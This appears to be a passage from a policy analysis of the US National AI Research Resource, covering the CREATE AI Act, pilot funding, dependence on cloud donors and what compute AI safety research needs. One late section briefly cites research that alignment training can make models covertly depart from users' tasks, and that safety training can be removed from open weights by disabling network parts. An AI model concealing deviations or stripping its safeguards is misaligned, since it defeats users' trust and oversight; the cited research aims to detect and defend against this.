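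The original clause required NSF to write guidelines encouraging resources developed to run the NAIRR to be open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse the code. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) extends those guidelines to contributed resources and also encourages interoperability. The guidelines would encourage these features only "to the extent practicable" and would not require them, so Amazon could donate credits for a closed service that works with no other cloud and still comply with the law.

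The Senate bill has no interoperability clause. Its open-source policy would cover software that runs the NAIRR and software that researchers develop with it, but not the products that companies contribute. The policy could help other scientists check and reuse results, but open code can still depend on a single cloud. If a researcher publishes a program that relies on Microsoft's cloud services throughout, others can read the code but may have to pay Microsoft to run it.

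Neither bill limits how much of the NAIRR's computing one supplier may provide, or reserves a share for public machines. The House text would require a public summary of the categories of resources and their sources, while the Senate text would require a summary of the categories alone. Neither summary would have to state how much each company supplied, and Congress would need that information to judge whether dependence was growing.

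There is also no rule against donors helping to choose projects. The blueprint strongly recommended that nobody with a conflict of interest involving a supplier review requests for extra computing. Suppliers already sit on the pilot's matching committee. Matching requires some technical advice from them, and a law could allow that while leaving the decision to people with no stake in the outcome.

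### Proposals for regulation and public computing since 2023

The AI Now Institute later took its case to the Federal Trade Commission, which invited comments on cloud computing in 2023. It argued that AI and cloud concentration strengthen each other. It said start-ups need credits or other deals with the large companies to enter the market, and customers face high costs if they switch. It urged the Commission to consider structural action against the largest cloud companies and to enforce competition law against restrictive licences and the bundling of services.

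These measures could work alongside the NAIRR. If regulators made it easier to move between clouds, a researcher with donated credits would be less tied to the donor. But competition enforcement would not by itself give a university any computing power, and the Commission could take years to win a case.

In November 2026, Klosowski proposed a more local form of public computing, in which universities and hospitals would pool their machines. A university with spare capacity might let another team test a model it had already built. Owners could put their own researchers first, and an agreement would state what each partner received in return for its electricity and staff time. Such a pool would reduce reliance on donors, but spare hours on scattered machines suit small tests better than long training runs, which need many connected GPUs.

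NSF is meanwhile funding a large public machine, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Antypas's slides, it has total funding of about $457 million and should open in the 2027 fiscal year. The facility will serve all fields of science, not just AI. Its first phase, Vista, already provides 608 of the pilot's 1,360 government H100s. NSF made the award in July 2024, roughly three years before the planned opening. A similar commitment in 2021 could have produced a public alternative by about 2024, when the pilot began. The institutes were therefore right that the NAIRR could not do without the large companies in the short term, but whether it would still need them over the medium term depended on what Congress chose to fund.

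## Whether the NAIRR is large enough to matter, and what it could do for AI safety research

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost of a full NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, but Congress gave the pilot $30 million for fiscal 2026. Neither sum would let universities build models to rival those of the largest companies, but some useful safety experiments cost only a few hundred dollars.

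### The planned budget and the actual one

The Task Force proposed spending $2.25 billion of the $2.6 billion on computing, data, software and training for researchers. Chips age quickly, so it wanted a new investment of $750 million every two years, with each set of resources lasting six years. It also budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation that would run the NAIRR and $5 million a year for outside evaluation.

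In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Its Senate counterpart proposed $30 million, according to the Council's *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Congress settled on $30 million, within a total of $8.75 billion for NSF, according to the University of Colorado's *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026). That is about a third of one percent of NSF's budget and 7 percent of the Task Force's yearly average.

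NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would cut the agency's spending on AI to $655 million, from $965 million in its plan for fiscal 2025. The request's chapter on AI supports moving the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage" but gives no figure for it. The White House asked for $3.96 billion for NSF as a whole, but in May the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). COSSA, an association of social science organisations, thought the House bill was unlikely to become law.

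In July 2026, the White House also pledged $5 billion from agencies including NSF and NASA to promote AI in science, though it expected federal research funding to fall overall in 2027 (Scientific American, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). The pledge would help the NAIRR only if the agencies spent some of the money on it.

NSF's main new effort to widen access relies on outside funding. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to 10 regional AI hubs, an average of $10 million each if it funds all 10. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, while states, universities, philanthropies and companies pool the computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said this would provide computing on a scale that "no individual stakeholder, and no federal program, could achieve alone". NSF encourages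 the hubs to connect with the NAIRR but does not require it.

NSF has put larger sums into related projects than Congress gave the pilot for 2026. In July it announced $83 million for data systems that it says complement the NAIRR. It is also giving $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, to build open models for science, and it says NVIDIA is adding $77 million.

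| Programme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR as the Task Force planned it | $2.6 billion over six years | Computing, data, software, training, management and evaluation |
| NAIRR pilot, fiscal 2026 | $30 million | The pilot |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Management, coordination and user support |
| Regional hubs | $100 million | Coordination, technical staff and training |
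| Data systems | $83 million | Data infrastructure |
| Open models for science | $75 million, plus $77 million from NVIDIA | Models for fields such as biology and materials science |

The operations centre's award is about an eighth of what the Task Force expected the operator to need each year. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) had reported a plan for $35 million a year, five times the eventual award.

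The $30 million understates the pilot's size because it leaves out company donations and machines funded from other budgets. If all of it went to renting GPUs at $3 per hour each, it would keep about 1,140 running for a year. At that price, the Task Force's $2.25 billion, spread evenly over six years, would keep about 14,300 running throughout.

### Frontier spending in 2026

Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments in November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is more than 340 times the Task Force's six-year budget of $2.6 billion. Much of the money will go on serving customers rather than on research, and the commitments may run for longer than six years. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so it took in the equivalent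 of the Task Force's entire budget about every two weeks.

The gap is also wide for a single researcher. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the Task Force's $433 million a year would support about 720 people and the actual $30 million would support 50, with nothing left for data, training or staff. OpenAI's costs are presumably below list price, but a university might have to pay close to it.

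The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to serve many users and to let some of them train "resource-intensive" models. NSF's current funding is enough to serve many users, but NSF could let someone train a large model only by turning most other users away.

Falling prices make the budget go further. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If a 13-fold annual drop applied to all of the NAIRR's work, $30 million would buy what had cost $390 million a year earlier.

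Epoch AI's estimate of falling prices covers only the price of getting answers of a fixed quality from finished models. GPU rental prices may not fall nearly as fast, and a researcher who needs the newest model still has to pay that model's price. Companies also benefit from cheaper computing, so the gap between them and universities can persist even as both get more for their money. The price fall helps most with questions that do not require the best model available, such as why a model of a certain ability misleads its users.

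Open-weight models also help, because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A university can therefore study a large model without paying to train one. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open models remain some months behind the best closed ones, but that lag matters little to many studies of how models work.

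### The claim that the NAIRR would make AI safer

The bill's sponsors include safety among their reasons for supporting it. In the announcement from Senator Todd Young's office, Young said the NAIRR would allow "advancements in AI innovation, deployment, and safety", and Heinrich spoke of "putting the right safeguards in place". Daniel Colson, who directs an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, said the bill would strengthen support for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. He considers this research necessary if people are to keep control of very capable AI. He also called scientists' ability to evaluate models independently "a national security and public safety imperative".

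The Task Force, which drew a third of its members from universities, made the milder claim that wider access could create opportunities in fields including safety, auditing, and testing and evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI policy group, lobbied for NAIRR funding but emphasized safety less. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that when the House passed the $30 million, the group's president, Brad Carson, praised the bill for "expanding the pool of researchers able to drive AI innovation". He mentioned AI risk in connection with federal standards instead.

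Colson's argument is right only if a lack of computing is one of the things holding safety researchers back. It clearly is for some kinds of work, but for others a small grant or an ordinary account with an AI company would be enough.

### How much computing safety research needs

Researchers do not need their own GPUs to test a company's model through paid access. They send it questions and score the answers. At Epoch AI's two prices, 100,000 questions would have cost $30,000 in January 2025 and about $40 by mid-2026. Tests in which a model works on a task for hours cost far more per attempt, judging by OpenAI's daily bills.

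Researchers who pay for access to a model normally see only its output. To examine its internals, they must load the weights onto a machine, record the activity inside the model as it runs, and change parts of it to see what happens. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so in practice a researcher needs two servers, with 1,280 gigabytes in total. That leaves 280 gigabytes for the model's working memory and the researcher's recordings. At $3 per GPU-hour, using both servers for a month costs about $35,000.

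Researchers can compress the model to save money. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes and fit on one server. But compression can change a model's behaviour, so the smaller version may not have the same flaws as the original.

Other researchers train small models to reproduce a failure so that they can find its cause. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 83 hours, for $250. Training a model with 70 times as many parameters on 70 times as much text takes 4,900 times the computing.

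| Work | What it needs | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model 100,000 test questions | Paid access | $40 to $30,000 |
| Examine a trillion-parameter open-weight model for a month | 16 GPUs | $35,000 |
| Train a one-billion-parameter model | 83 GPU-hours | $250 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model | About 408,000 GPU-hours | $1.2 million |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and repeated experiments, and a real study might train dozens of small models. Even so, all but the last item would fit within a modest award. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take all 1,360 of the pilot's government H100s for nearly two weeks.

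It is less certain how much researchers can learn about the most advanced systems from the cheap experiments. Some failures may appear only in models too large or too capable for a university to train, and a cause that researchers find in a small model may not apply to a large one. Open-weight models reduce this problem because someone else has already paid to train them. Researchers can examine the finished model, but they cannot rerun its training with one factor changed, which would be the best way to find the cause of a failure.

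### Safety projects in the pilot

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including testing, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and resistance to attack. Health, the environment and education came second. In May 2024, the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects and listed AI safety and deepfake detection among their subjects.

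One of those early awards gave Srikumar, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. He planned to test ways of compressing language models without damaging what they had learned. If the award was in GPU-hours, it would cost $60,000 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's median researcher spends that much on AI in 25 working days. The award would also equal between four and five GPUs running continuously for six months, the time the first call allowed for a project.

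Two papers are closer to what Colson had in mind. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that alignment training can cause language models to depart from the user's task without disclosing it. This side effect is hard to spot because the training is supposed to make models more trustworthy. Someone with a model's weights may also be able to undo its safety training by disabling the parts of the network that the training depends on. *NeuronGuard* (2026) presents a method that redistributes the safety signal so that it survives such damage. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers cannot take back after release.

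Both papers cite NAIRR awards by number, but their acknowledgements do not state how much computing the awards provided. That makes it hard to judge how much computing the pilot's safety findings required, or whether the researchers could have produced them without the pilot. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* also had support from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NSF could make this easier to judge by publishing each project's allocation beside its results.

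The pilot's safety work is part of a general science programme. David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, for example, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to model proteins, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

### What computing cannot provide

A researcher with plenty of GPUs still cannot examine a model that its developer has not released. Companies let evaluators they choose examine such models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research and two others as evaluators. Both companies can remove some confidential material from the evaluators' reports.

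This limits Colson's claim about independent evaluation more than his claim about alignment research. Researchers can develop an alignment method on an open-weight model, and a company can later adopt it for a closed one. But they can't evaluate an unreleased model without access to it, and neither version of the CREATE AI Act would require a company to grant that access. OpenAI and Anthropic already contribute to the pilot, so NSF could ask for access when it negotiates donations. The companies might refuse, or agree only for groups they already trust.

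Donated resources can also come with terms. Under the pilot's first call, eligibility rules differed between resources. A provider's ordinary terms of use may forbid attempts to make a model produce dangerous instructions, which some safety tests require. The call also required that all results be "open and publishable". That suits most science, but a team that discovers a reliable way to get a model to help with a weapon would have good reason to withhold the details.

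General-purpose computing speeds up the development of AI as well as research on its safety. Srikumar's work on compressing models, for example, could help safety researchers fit a large model on one server, and it could equally help a company run its models more cheaply. NSF says that evaluating compressed models might speed their adoption.

If the NAIRR's $30 million is too little to matter beside Anthropic's spending, it is also too little to speed up the leading companies much, unless a university finds a better method that they can copy. Small safety experiments can still produce new knowledge on that budget. The programme probably helps safety more than it adds to the risk from AI, if enough of the computing goes to safety work.

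### What the bills reserve for safety

Neither bill sets aside any computing or money for safety research. Young's announcement listed "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research first among the NAIRR's aims, but the word "safety" does not appear in the text Congress published. The bill's research aims are broad enough that NSF could favour safety, as it did in the pilot's first call, or ignore it.

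The House Science Committee's substitute does more. Besides the review of resources for safety concerns, it would require training for new users on the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems. The training might make users more careful, but it would not give safety projects any GPU time. The bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the federal centre for evaluating AI, support the NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate". If NIST had staff and money to spare, that could bring government evaluators and university researchers together.

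The House Science Committee put most of its safety provisions in other bills. It says that at the same June session it added interpretability research to the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also require the federal centre to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. It also added support for independent testing to the Workforce for AI Trust Act. Congress could pass either these bills or the CREATE AI Act alone, in which case the people with a mandate to test models might not be the ones with the computing.

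At these prices, reserving a small share of the budget for safety research would buy a lot of computing. Ten percent of the 2026 appropriation is $3 million, enough for one million GPU-hours at $3 each, or 50 awards the size of Srikumar's. NSF would have to decide what qualified, and applicants would have an incentive to describe ordinary work on reliability or compression as safety research.
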